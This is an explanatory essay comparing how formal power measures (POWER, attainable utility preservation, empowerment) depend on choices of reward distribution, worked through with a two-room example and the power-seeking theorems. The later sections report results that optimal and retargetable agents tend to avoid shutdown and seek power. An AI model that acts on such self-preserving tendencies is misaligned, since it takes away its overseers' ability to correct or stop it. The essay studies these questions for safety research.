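# The choice of reward distribution in POWER and attainable utility measures, compared with the choices inside empowerment

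## The measures and the terms they use

A formal measure of power is a number representing how much an agent (a person or a computer program) could bring about from its current situation. AI safety researchers want such measures for two purposes, both described in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026). The first is to recognise when an AI system is amassing power, which can't be done without measuring power. The second is to notice when people are losing control to AI systems, perhaps through many small transfers that each look unremarkable, and this requires tracking the power people still hold.

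Power is hard to measure because it seems to be power to do something, and people disagree about what is worth doing. The goal is also often unknown. A developer may know the environment a system will run in without knowing exactly what the system will end up optimising. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite work arguing that people's goals change and that observers cannot fully identify them. A useful measure would therefore let someone say that a system has more power than it had last month, or that a person has less, before anyone has settled what either should want.

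One way to measure an agent's power is to work out how well it could do at each of a large number of possible goals if it were pursuing that goal, and average the results. By this measure, money gives a person power because it helps with most things they might want, and physical restraints take power away because they get in the way of most of those things. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives both examples and defines POWER, which averages over a probability distribution of goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a similar idea to limit side effects. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of goals other than its task. Both POWER and AUP require someone to supply the goals.

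The other way is to leave goals out and measure influence. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent's sensor later registers. An agent that can perform a hundred different actions but always perceives the same result has no control over the world, while one that can reliably force the world into either of two states, and can tell them apart, has two options. The measure does not require a judgment about whether either option is worth having. Klyubin and colleagues call it universal because it does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of the actions and states.

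Whether the goal-free route avoids the difficulty depends on what it means for a measure to build in values. A measure builds in values if its ranking of two situations depends on a judgement about which outcomes or goals matter. Counting the exits from a building does not build in values, because people who disagree about what matters will still get the same number if they agree on what an exit is. Counting only the exits that lead somewhere pleasant does, because it requires a judgement about which places are pleasant. Treating all goals as equally likely also involves a judgement about goals, even if it is never stated, and so does leaving a goal off the list.

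*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, deliberately makes alignment with the person's own values central to its definition, so someone can be disempowered without losing any capacity. By contrast, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires an admissible power measure to be "prior-free", meaning that it must not depend on a distribution over reward functions (a reward function is roughly one possible goal). The paper's reason is that the human in its model has a single utility function. This removes the need to average over goals, but only by taking as given the human's goal, which POWER and empowerment try to leave open.

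### Decision processes and goals

POWER and AUP both use the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of choices made one step at a time. An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the world can be in, and a set of actions. It also has transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. For example, a robot in a corridor that takes the action "go left" might reach the left-hand room with probability 0.9 and stay where it is with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got into the corridor.

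A standard MDP also includes a reward function, which specifies the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues remove it and call what remains a rewardless MDP. This lets them vary the goal while keeping the environment fixed.

A reward function represents one possible goal by assigning a number to each state. It can be arbitrarily complex, or as simple as an indicator reward, which gives 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. In a world with three states and two actions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies.

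Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81, and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. As γ rises from near 0 to near 1, the agent goes from considering almost only the immediate reward to weighing distant rewards nearly as much.

The optimal value of a state, under one given reward function, is the most discounted reward an agent could collect starting from there:

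$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

Here π ranges over policies, and the expectation is over the randomness in the transitions. Suppose an agent is in a state with reward 0 and can move permanently to a state with reward 1 or to one with reward 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the first move yields a total discounted reward of 9 and the second yields 4.5, so the optimal value is 9. The AUP paper calls this quantity attainable utility, which is a helpful name because the agent could attain this much but may attain less. An agent that moves to the worse state gets only 4.5, even though its optimal value before the move was 9.

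Optimal value is defined for a single reward function. A reward distribution assigns probabilities to many reward functions, and POWER is the average optimal value over such a distribution, apart from some normalisation.

### Influence in bits

Empowerment comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 for messages sent over unreliable lines. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's action as the message sent and its later sensor reading as the message received. The channel is everything in between, including the agent's body and the world around it.

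Mutual information measures how much the received signal reveals, on average, about the signal that went in. Imagine a panel with two buttons and a lamp. One button turns the lamp red, the other turns it green, and a person presses each half the time. Someone who sees only the lamp can work out which button the person pressed, and this is worth exactly 1 bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the lamp lights up at random whatever the person does, the mutual information is 0. If faulty wiring produces the wrong colour one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, write the quantity as

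$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where X is the action and Y the result. H(Y) is the entropy of the result, which is the uncertainty about it beforehand, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. With the faulty lamp, beforehand there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour, and knowing the button still leaves about 0.47 bits.

Mutual information depends on the person's habits as well as on the wiring. With a faultless lamp and someone who presses the red button nine times out of ten, it drops from 1 bit to about 0.47, because an observer could have guessed "red" without looking. This is awkward for a measure of power, since the panel gives a person with a fondness for red just as much control as it gives anybody else. Channel capacity gets rid of the dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of pressing could produce:

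$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

The faultless panel has a capacity of 1 bit whoever is using it, even if that person never touches the buttons.

Optimal value and channel capacity therefore both contain a maximum, and both describe what an agent could do rather than what it does. Optimal value comes from the policy that best serves a given goal, whereas capacity comes from the distribution of actions whose results are easiest to tell apart. An agent need not have any reason to act according to that distribution. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising behaviour as a way to score a state and do not claim that it predicts what the human will do.

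### Two rooms

One way to distinguish the measures is to ask which of two rooms gives the person who enters it more power. Room L offers two actions, one that brings about a clinic and one that brings about a school. Room R offers three actions, each of which paints a wall a different shade of red. Every action takes one step and always works, and every outcome is permanent.

Many people would readily choose Room L and, if asked why, would talk about what clinics and schools are for. That reason is a judgement about which outcomes matter, and without it they would have very little basis for choosing. In a rewardless MDP, the person can reach two permanent states from Room L and three from Room R. Labels such as "clinic" and "crimson" have no effect on the transition probabilities, so on structure alone Room R offers everything that Room L does and one more option. Preferring Room R is not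 absurd either, since a restorer who has to match a damaged fresco may care a great deal about the shade.

Three shades of red could be counted as one outcome, a red wall. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced empowerment, faced this problem from the start. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, they ask whether turning a book's page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. Both actions leave the same page visible, but the reader sees and feels different things along the way. The three define what an agent does solely by what the agent perceives. Under this definition, the number of outcomes in Room R depends on the person's eyesight, and someone who cannot distinguish the shades has only one.

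### How the measures came about

Klyubin and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire developed empowerment because they were dissatisfied with utility functions that a designer had to invent afresh for each system and task, rather than as a contribution to AI safety. They looked to biology for something more general. The companion paper observes that a bacterium seems to pursue sugar, a chimpanzee social status, and a person money. These goals are specific to each creature, but they all bring more options. The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where players do better if they maintain their "mobility", the number of moves open to them. They proposed that a single quantity might underlie all of these, and summed up the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

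Salge and colleagues open their 2013 survey of empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather have one, even with no bottle to open. They describe empowerment as local, universal and task-independent, but caution that applying the measure still involves several choices that can change the result.

AI safety researchers then put empowerment to two opposite uses. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed limiting an AI system's side effects by keeping its own empowerment low, reasoning that an agent with more control tends to cause larger side effects. In 2017, Salge and Polani suggested that a robot should keep the empowerment of nearby humans high, as part of a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics. Researchers later turned Salge and Polani's idea into algorithms for AI assistants, usually replacing the channel capacity with a quantity that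 is easier to compute.

Turner and colleagues proposed AUP in 2019 as an alternative to the first of these uses, objecting that empowerment is too sensitive to how one encodes the actions. They were concerned about designers who specify a task wrongly. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a badly written reward function, correcting the function afterwards does not mend the equipment. They penalised the agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals, and found that this reduced damage even when they generated those goals at random. This was puzzling, because random goals contain no information about what the designers want. Turner said on the podcast AXRP that he had no formal explanation in 2019, and that he wrote the POWER paper to find out what about the structure of the world makes the method work.

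The POWER paper first appeared in December 2019 and reached its conference version in 2021. It addressed a dispute over whether highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others had argued that they would, and critics had replied that this merely projects human instincts onto machines. A definition of power made it possible to prove theorems on the question, at least for agents that act optimally. Turner and colleagues presented POWER as matching intuition in cases where empowerment does not. They also stated that POWER is sensitive to the choice of reward distribution.

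The most recent measures quantify people's power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power as essentially the effective number of goals they can achieve, given what they know and how they actually tend to decide. In their August 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive much of the measure from axioms and object that channel capacity "lacks a clear interpretation" in terms of the capability to attain goals, which they regard as a key aspect of power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since put empowerment and this goal-based measure into one mathematical framework and constructed environments in which the two measures rank two arrangements differently by how much power each leaves a person.

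## POWER as average optimal value over a chosen distribution

Turner and colleagues base POWER on what philosophers call the dispositional view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value represents the ability to achieve one goal, so they average it over many goals. They then correct this average to get POWER.

### From average optimal value to POWER

The plain average is their Definition 5.1:

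$$V^*_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

Here 𝒟 is the reward distribution. One could estimate the quantity by drawing a reward function R from 𝒟, finding the best policy for it, computing the discounted reward that policy collects from s, and averaging over many draws. The policy can change from draw to draw because the definition assumes that the agent knows its goal before it acts. In Room L, an agent that already knows the rewards for the clinic and the school takes the better one, while an agent that had to act before learning them would get an average outcome.

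The only condition on 𝒟 is that rewards stay within fixed bounds, so that the average exists. 𝒟 can cover every reward function within those bounds or put all its probability on a single one.

Turner and colleagues find two faults with the plain average. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, over which it has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, since a reward of 1 at every step already adds up to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Definition 5.2 corrects both:

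$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting R(s) deals with the first fault. Two rooms with identical exits should give the same power even if one has a better view, but without the subtraction, every goal that rewards the view would raise that room's score. The subtraction removes only the current reward. If the agent can stay in the room or return, later visits still count because the agent can decide whether to make them.

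The remaining rewards arrive at least one step from now, so their discounts are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the reciprocal of that sum, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER therefore does too, whatever the discount rate. Suppose the reward of Room L averages 0.5 and the better of its two outcomes averages 2/3. At γ = 0.9 the average optimal value is 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 6, and multiplying by 1/9 gives a POWER of 2/3. At γ = 0.99 the average optimal value rises to 66.5, but POWER is still 2/3.

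The discount rate affects POWER when an agent cannot stay in the state it prefers. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state that sends it straight back. Under the IID uniform distribution, which draws each state's reward independently and evenly from 0 to 1, the first state's POWER is about 2/3 when γ is near 0. As γ approaches 1, its POWER falls towards 7/12, because an agent that prefers the neighbouring state can be there only every other step. If the agent could stay in the neighbouring state, POWER would be 2/3 at every discount rate.

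Reversible moves limit how much the reward distribution can matter. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other for certain in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the width of the reward range. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01 under any distribution. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that when γ = 1, POWER is the same in every state if the agent can get from any state to any other. For a very patient agent, then, the choice of distribution affects how states rank mainly when some moves are hard to undo. The two rooms are an extreme case, since every outcome is permanent.

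### The two rooms under different distributions

Because each outcome in the two rooms takes one step and lasts forever, the POWER of a room is just the expected reward of the best outcome it offers. Under the IID uniform distribution, a room with k outcomes gives the agent the best of k independent draws. The chance that all k draws fall below some number x is x to the power k, so the expected maximum is

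$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - x^k\right)dx = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

Room L, with two outcomes, has a POWER of 2/3, and Room R, with its three shades of red, has 3/4. A room with a single exit would have 1/2, because an agent with no choices still gets an average reward. Turner proves that no state can score lower under this distribution. Each further exit adds less than the one before.

With indicator rewards, each goal rewards one outcome, and the agent gets 1 if it can reach that outcome and 0 if it can't. POWER is then the total prior weight of the reachable outcomes. If each of the five outcomes has weight 1/5, Room L has a POWER of 2/5 and Room R has 3/5. But someone who thinks a clinic and a school are likelier goals than particular shades of paint might give those two 0.3 each and the three shades 0.4 together. Room L would then have a POWER of 0.6 and Room R would have 0.4.

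| Reward distribution | POWER of Room L | POWER of Room R |
|---|---|---|
| IID uniform | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Indicator rewards, equal weights | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Indicator rewards, 0.3 each for clinic and school | 3/5 | 2/5 |

The environment is the same in every row, so changing the reward distribution alone changes which room gives a person more power.

Even if everyone agrees not to favour any outcome, they still have to decide whether goals are all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, because that choice can reverse a ranking. The first two distributions in the table both treat the outcomes alike, and both put Room R ahead, but they disagree if a third option tosses a coin and sends the agent either to a room with one exit or to a room with four. Turner and colleagues compare actions by the expected POWER of the states they lead to. Under the IID uniform distribution, the coin toss has an expected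 POWER of (1/2 + 4/5)/2 = 0.65, slightly less than Room L's 0.667. With equally weighted indicator rewards, every exit adds the same amount, so the coin toss, with an average of 2.5 exits, ranks above Room L, which has two.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and give a more extreme example than the two rooms. One state in their example environment is terminal, so the agent can never leave it. They note elsewhere that models of an agent's task often use terminal states to represent shutdown. If 𝒟 puts all its probability on the indicator reward for that state, the state has the maximum possible POWER, although the agent there has no options. They then use theorems about what holds for most distributions to explain in what sense such a state has less POWER than one with more options.

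This can also happen with less extreme weights. Under the third distribution in the table, an agent permanently in the clinic, unable to affect anything, has a POWER of 0.3, while an agent that can choose between two shades of red has about 0.27. POWER therefore measures how well the agent's situation suits the goals in the distribution, which includes good fortune as well as control.

Some comparisons come out the same under every distribution. A room offering all five outcomes can never have less POWER than Room L or Room R, because the agent can do anything there that it could do in either of those rooms. When each option offers something the other lacks, the ranking can depend on the distribution. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which studies power-seeking in an abstract decision-theoretic framework, similarly concludes that without substantive information about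 an agent's final goals, one cannot always rank its options by power. It argues that the idea of power as a useful means to many ends has some truth but may have limited predictive value.

Turner proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, changing the reward distribution can change POWER at any state by at most the total variation distance between the old distribution and the new one, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Going from the second row of the table to the third shifts a fifth of the probability from shades to buildings. Room L gains 0.2 and Room R loses 0.2, the most that the theorem allows. Under the IID uniform distribution the rooms are only 1/12 apart, so the theorem guarantees their ranking only for distributions within a total variation distance of 1/24. That margin is fairly small, given how little most people could say to justify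 choosing the uniform distribution over a nearby alternative.

One could defend a particular distribution as a forecast. Turner and colleagues often describe 𝒟 as prior beliefs about which reward function an agent will have. On this reading, someone who gives the clinic a weight of 0.3 is predicting how likely the agent is to have that goal, and need not think the goal a good one. This makes sense for a developer who wants to know what an unfinished system is likely to do, but it works less well as an account of power. If everyone confidently predicts that a prisoner will want only to remain in the cell, then using that forecast as 𝒟 gives the prisoner maximal POWER. Anyone who still regards the prisoner as powerless is giving weight to goals the prisoner could have had, and forecasting can't determine how much weight those goals deserve.

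### Probability and scale

The size of the rewards can act as a weight, just as probabilities do. This follows from two results in Turner's dissertation. If 𝒟 is a mixture of distributions, its POWER is the weighted average of their POWERs. Multiplying every reward by a positive number m and adding a constant b changes POWER to m × POWER + b.

Suppose that 𝒟 consists of a finite list of reward functions, where the i-th has probability pᵢ and gives state s a POWER of Pᵢ(s). If someone rescales each reward function by its own mᵢ and adds its own bᵢ, the new POWER is

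$$\sum_i p_i\left(m_i P_i(s) + b_i\right) = \sum_i (p_i m_i)\,P_i(s) + \sum_i p_i b_i.$$

The last sum is the same at every state, so the added constants cannot change the ranking of states. In the other sum, probability and scale appear only as the product pᵢmᵢ. Doubling one goal's rewards therefore has the same effect on the ranking as doubling its probability and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1.

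In the two rooms, equally weighted indicator rewards give Room L 2/5 and Room R 3/5. If the clinic and the school each give a reward of 2 instead of 1, Room L rises to 4/5 while Room R stays at 3/5. Keeping every reward at 1 but giving the clinic and the school weights of 2/7 each, and each shade a weight of 1/7, produces the same ratio, 4/7 to 3/7. Someone who doubled the rewards could truthfully say that all five goals were equally likely, even though the clinic and the school counted twice as much as the shades.

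Watching the agent would not reveal which scale is correct, because the same policies are optimal whether it gets 1 or 2 for the clinic and 0 for everything else. Economists face a similar difficulty when they try to compare one person's utility with another's.

The obvious remedy is to put all goals on a common scale, which can be done in more than one way. Suppose 𝒟 gives probability 0.6 to a goal that either the clinic or the school would satisfy equally well, and 0.4 to a goal that only the crimson wall would satisfy. One rule makes each goal's rewards run from 0 to 1. The first goal then gives a reward of 1 for either building, and Room L scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4. Another rule makes each goal's rewards add up to 1 across the outcomes. The first goal then gives only 0.5 for either building, and Room R scores higher, 0.4 to 0.3. An easily satisfied goal has the same maximum reward as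 a demanding one under the first rule, but a lower one under the second. Both rules are defensible, and the choice depends on how much one thinks each kind of goal should count.

Under the IID uniform distribution, goals with large differences in reward between outcomes also influence the ranking more than goals with small differences. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, but the reward functions are not rescaled to fill that range. If a draw gives all five outcomes rewards close to 0.5, it hardly affects the comparison between the rooms, because an agent with that goal would do about equally well in either. A draw with a reward of 0.95 in one room and nothing above 0.2 in the other has a large effect. A designer who wanted every goal to have equal influence would have to rescale the draws.

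### Taking the mean and assuming optimal play

Averaging is itself a choice among several ways to summarise the optimal values. One could instead judge each room by the goal it serves worst, but with indicator rewards both rooms would score 0, because each leaves some goal out of reach. One could also compare how often each room is the better one. Under the IID uniform distribution, the best of the five outcomes is in Room R three times out of five, and this 3/5 to 2/5 split looks like a bigger difference than 3/4 against 2/3. Unlike this comparison, the mean depends on how much better a room is for each goal, so a large advantage for a few goals can outweigh a small disadvantage for many.

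Turner and colleagues prove that these two ways of comparing options can disagree, because an action can lead to a state with higher optimal value on average and still be suboptimal for most reward functions. Their Proposition B.1 gives an example that uses the IID uniform distribution and lets γ approach 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

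The blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives an everyday example, prompted by a problem that Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy noticed in an earlier interpretation of the power-seeking theorem. A person can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career but still allows college afterwards. Assume that only the careers carry rewards, that these rewards are independent and uniform, and that the person is patient but would rather not waste time. Trade school leaves all three careers open, so its POWER is close to 3/4, while college leaves two open and has a POWER of 2/3. In two cases out of three, the best career is one of the college careers, and going to trade school first only loses a little time. In the remaining case, trade school gives access to the best career. That gain is large enough to outweigh the small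 losses in the average, so trade school has higher POWER even though going straight to college is better for most goals.

POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy for its goal. Turner and colleagues point out that this gives odd results for lotteries. A person could follow a policy that picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues make the problem precise with an environment that has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. From the starting state, half the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. From the left-hand state, half the actions lead to one permanent outcome and half to another. From the right-hand state, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

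An agent that explores by trying random actions will soon learn to reach both outcomes on the left and the common outcome on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, ordinary POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. The right-hand value includes the two outcomes that the agent has no realistic chance of reaching. In practice, the agent can reach only one outcome on the right, so its score there should be 1/2.

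To allow for this, Turner and colleagues define a suboptimal version of POWER. It replaces the optimal policy with a function, *pol*, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would follow, which is informally the best policy it knows about. They show that an agent can gain this kind of power by learning, without any change in the environment. At the starting state, an agent acting at random gets the average reward, which is 1/2 in the uniform case. Once it has learned everything except the two rare actions, it can choose among three outcomes and gets 3/4. With full knowledge, it can choose among five and gets 5/6.

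The suboptimal version requires someone to specify *pol* as well as 𝒟. *pol* need not build in values, because what an agent knows how to do is mostly a factual matter, but it can make the choice of 𝒟 more important. For example, a program might play chess superbly but act at random for any other goal. Its suboptimal POWER would be barely above that of an agent that always acts at random when averaged over a wide range of goals, but close to the maximum when averaged over goals that mostly involve winning at chess. Ordinary POWER would not reflect the program's narrow skills, because it is calculated as if the program pursued every goal optimally.

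## Results meant to hold for most reward distributions

Turner and colleagues take any bounded reward distribution, form every variant that swaps rewards between states, and count how many variants give one state more POWER than another, so they do not need to defend one distribution as the right one. The earlier blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* framed such questions as probabilities given "some prior beliefs about the agent's utility function", and someone would still have to supply those beliefs.

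A permutation reassigns the same collection of rewards among the states, so an indicator reward for the clinic can become one for the school, but never one that rewards both. Permuting a distribution means permuting every reward function in it while keeping the probabilities. The orbit of a distribution is the set of all distributions that permuting it can produce.

The environment has seven states: the two rooms, the clinic, the school, and three shades of red, say crimson, scarlet and ruby. If the starting distribution puts all its probability on the clinic being the goal, its orbit has seven members, one for each state that could be the goal. The IID uniform distribution is the only member of its orbit, because shuffling independent draws from the same range doesn't change their distribution.

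Definition 6.5 then says what "most" means. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two states. Turner and colleagues write f₁ ≥ₘₒₛₜ f₂ when, for every distribution 𝒟 in the class under study,

$$\left|\{\mathcal D'\in \text{orbit}(\mathcal D): f_1(\mathcal D')>f_2(\mathcal D')\}\right| \;\ge\; \left|\{\mathcal D'\in \text{orbit}(\mathcal D): f_1(\mathcal D')<f_2(\mathcal D')\}\right|.$$

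They compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit, with ties counting for neither side. In the orbit of the clinic goal, three members give Room R more POWER and two give Room L more. The other two reward the rooms themselves and are ties, because POWER leaves out the current state's reward and nobody can return to either room. A room has "at least as much POWER for most distributions" as another if it wins or ties the vote in every orbit, so if two rooms had two exits each, each would have at least as much as the other.

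### The pairing argument

Proposition 6.6 applies when one state offers a copy of another's options. Turner and colleagues describe a state's options by listing how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state under each policy, leaving out policies that are never the single best choice for any goal. The first state offers a copy of the second's options if swapping some pairs of states turns every entry on the second's list into an entry on the first's. The first state then has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward distributions, at every discount rate. If the first state also offers options outside the copy, it is false that the second has at least as much POWER as the first for most distributions.

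Room R offers a copy of what Room L offers. The swap φ exchanges Room L with Room R, the clinic with crimson, and the school with scarlet, and leaves ruby in place. If some distribution 𝒟 gives Room L more POWER than Room R, we can apply φ to 𝒟.

Crimson and scarlet now carry the rewards that the clinic and the school had. An agent in Room R can therefore do everything that an agent in Room L could do under 𝒟, and it has ruby as well, so Room R now has at least as much POWER as Room L had before. Meanwhile, the clinic and the school carry the old rewards of crimson and scarlet. Under 𝒟, Room R offered both of those and ruby, so Room L now has at most the POWER that Room R had before. Putting these together gives

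$$\text{POWER}_{\varphi\cdot\mathcal D}(L)\;\le\;\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(R)\;<\;\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(L)\;\le\;\text{POWER}_{\varphi\cdot\mathcal D}(R).$$

Every distribution that favours Room L therefore has a partner that favours Room R. No two distributions share a partner, because applying φ twice restores the original distribution. So at least as many members of the orbit favour Room R as favour Room L, whatever 𝒟 is.

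This includes distributions chosen to favour Room L, such as the indicator rewards that gave the clinic and the school 0.3 each. There are 210 distinct ways to assign that distribution's weights to the seven states. Although Room R's only advantage is one more shade of paint, it has more POWER in 131 of them, while Room L has more in 55 and the rooms tie in 24.

If no permutation changes a distribution, its orbit has only one member, so a result that holds for most of the orbit holds for the distribution itself. Room R therefore has at least as much POWER as Room L under every IID distribution, uniform or not. This result is useful to anyone who has already decided to treat the states alike and is unsure only about the shape of the distribution.

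### From rooms to shutdown

Proposition 6.9 extends the argument to actions. Suppose the options that one action opens up include a copy of those opened up by a second action. If the agent cannot return to its starting point after the second action, the first leads to at least as much expected POWER for most distributions. If the agent can also reach the states in question only through these two actions, the first is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would only remove options, so optimal policies tend not to do it.

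Exact copies are hard to find. If the clinic were two steps away and every shade of red one step away, the discounting would differ and no swap would line the two rooms up. Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by covering only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the pattern an agent settles into, such as staying in one state or cycling between several, and not on the route it takes to get there. Suppose one set of patterns contains a copy of another set, and neither shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be best for some goal. Then for most distributions, the best pattern is at least as likely to lie in the larger set as in the smaller one.

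Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where the agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, an agent maximising average reward tends to end up somewhere other than the first. It may still pass through the first state. For example, a robot may pause in the centre of a room, but it tends not to stay at that exact spot for good. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, such as shutdown, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

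Pac-Man, with its usual rules but without its usual scoring, illustrates these results. If the player goes left, a ghost will catch it and the game will end in one particular final screen. Going right keeps thousands of other long-run patterns within reach. In a simplified case where an agent can choose among 1,000 permanent states with different rewards, one of which is shutdown, shutdown is the best choice in exactly one of every 1,000 permutations of the rewards.

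### What someone still has to choose

The vote gives every member of an orbit equal weight, so a desire for ruby paint counts as much towards calling a room powerful as a desire for a clinic. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people might expect some members to come up more often in practice. In the orbit of the clinic goal, Room R won by three to two. Someone who thinks that agents are twice as likely to want a clinic or a school as any other state would count four for Room L and three for Room R. That person could accept the theorem but would object to weighting the members equally. The vote therefore makes it unnecessary to choose a starting distribution, but still requires a judgement about how much weight to give its permuted versions.

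The permutations also act on a list of states that someone chose. The count of 131 to 55 came from shuffling all seven states, including the rooms. Shuffling only the five outcomes, with the rooms' rewards fixed at zero, would give ten arrangements, and Room R would win nine of them. A longer list of shades would increase its lead further.

The results also compare only two rooms at a time, a point made in another of the paper's footnotes. If we add a third room with a single exit and permute a reward function that gives all six outcomes different rewards, Room L has more POWER than the one-exit room in two thirds of the permutations, and Room R has more than Room L in three fifths. Although each comparison holds in most permutations, the complete ranking, with Room R at the top and the one-exit room at the bottom, holds in only one third.

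The relation does not rank every pair of options. The coin toss between a room with one exit and a room with four ranked below Room L under the IID uniform distribution and above it under equally weighted indicator rewards. If every state has its own equally weighted indicator reward, each of these distributions is the only member of its orbit. The two orbits then give opposite rankings, so neither option has at least as much POWER as the other "for most distributions". Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in an environment can make the copying condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy.

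### Agents that do not optimise

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They consider any procedure that takes an adjustable setting and produces a choice. The setting could be a reward function or just a number from 1 to 6. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a permutation of the setting can always turn a choice of A into a choice of B. By the same pairing argument, at least as many settings in each orbit then lead to B as to A.

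In a small version of Pac-Man, the agent can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and each setting assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in one of six ways. Death has the highest utility in two settings and a fruit in four, so an agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility survives under most settings. An agent that picks an outcome at random also survives more often than not, whatever the setting. An agent that chooses death under every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

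Turner and Tadepalli also measure the size of the majority. If n permutations can each turn a choice of A into a choice of B without producing the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit lead to B as to A. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is climbing down the ladder. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to climb down.

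The larger the majority, the more uneven a prior can be without reversing the result. If n times as many settings lead to B as to A, and no setting in the orbit is more than n times as likely as any other, then B is still at least as likely as A. With a four-to-one majority, the result holds for any prior that stays within a factor of four. The two rooms have no such margin, because three shades contain only one copy of two buildings, so n is 1. Doubling the weight of the clinic and the school was therefore enough to put Room L ahead.

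The 2022 version also lets someone restrict the settings to a plausible set. The orbit then includes only permutations that stay inside the set, so only those can help establish retargetability. For example, if the designer of a game-playing agent considers only reward functions that value keys above swords, swapping the two rewards produces a function outside the set, and that swap no longer counts. The restriction builds prior knowledge about goals into the theorem, but someone has to decide which settings are plausible, and the theorem still counts each remaining setting once.

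Whether a system is retargetable also depends on what it can learn to do. Turner and Tadepalli report that DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. No permutation of the rewards for the game's items will make it leave, so the theorem implies nothing about whether it tends to leave. They expect Go-Explore, a later method that explores far more of the game, to be much more retargetable, and speculate that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable.

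### Most of an orbit and most of everything

The LessWrong post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* argues that people would take "most distributions" to mean a high probability, under a broad prior over all reward distributions, that one state has more POWER than another, rather than a majority within each orbit. It also argues that the permutations do not account for the structure of the environment, and that the approach comes close to assuming its conclusion.

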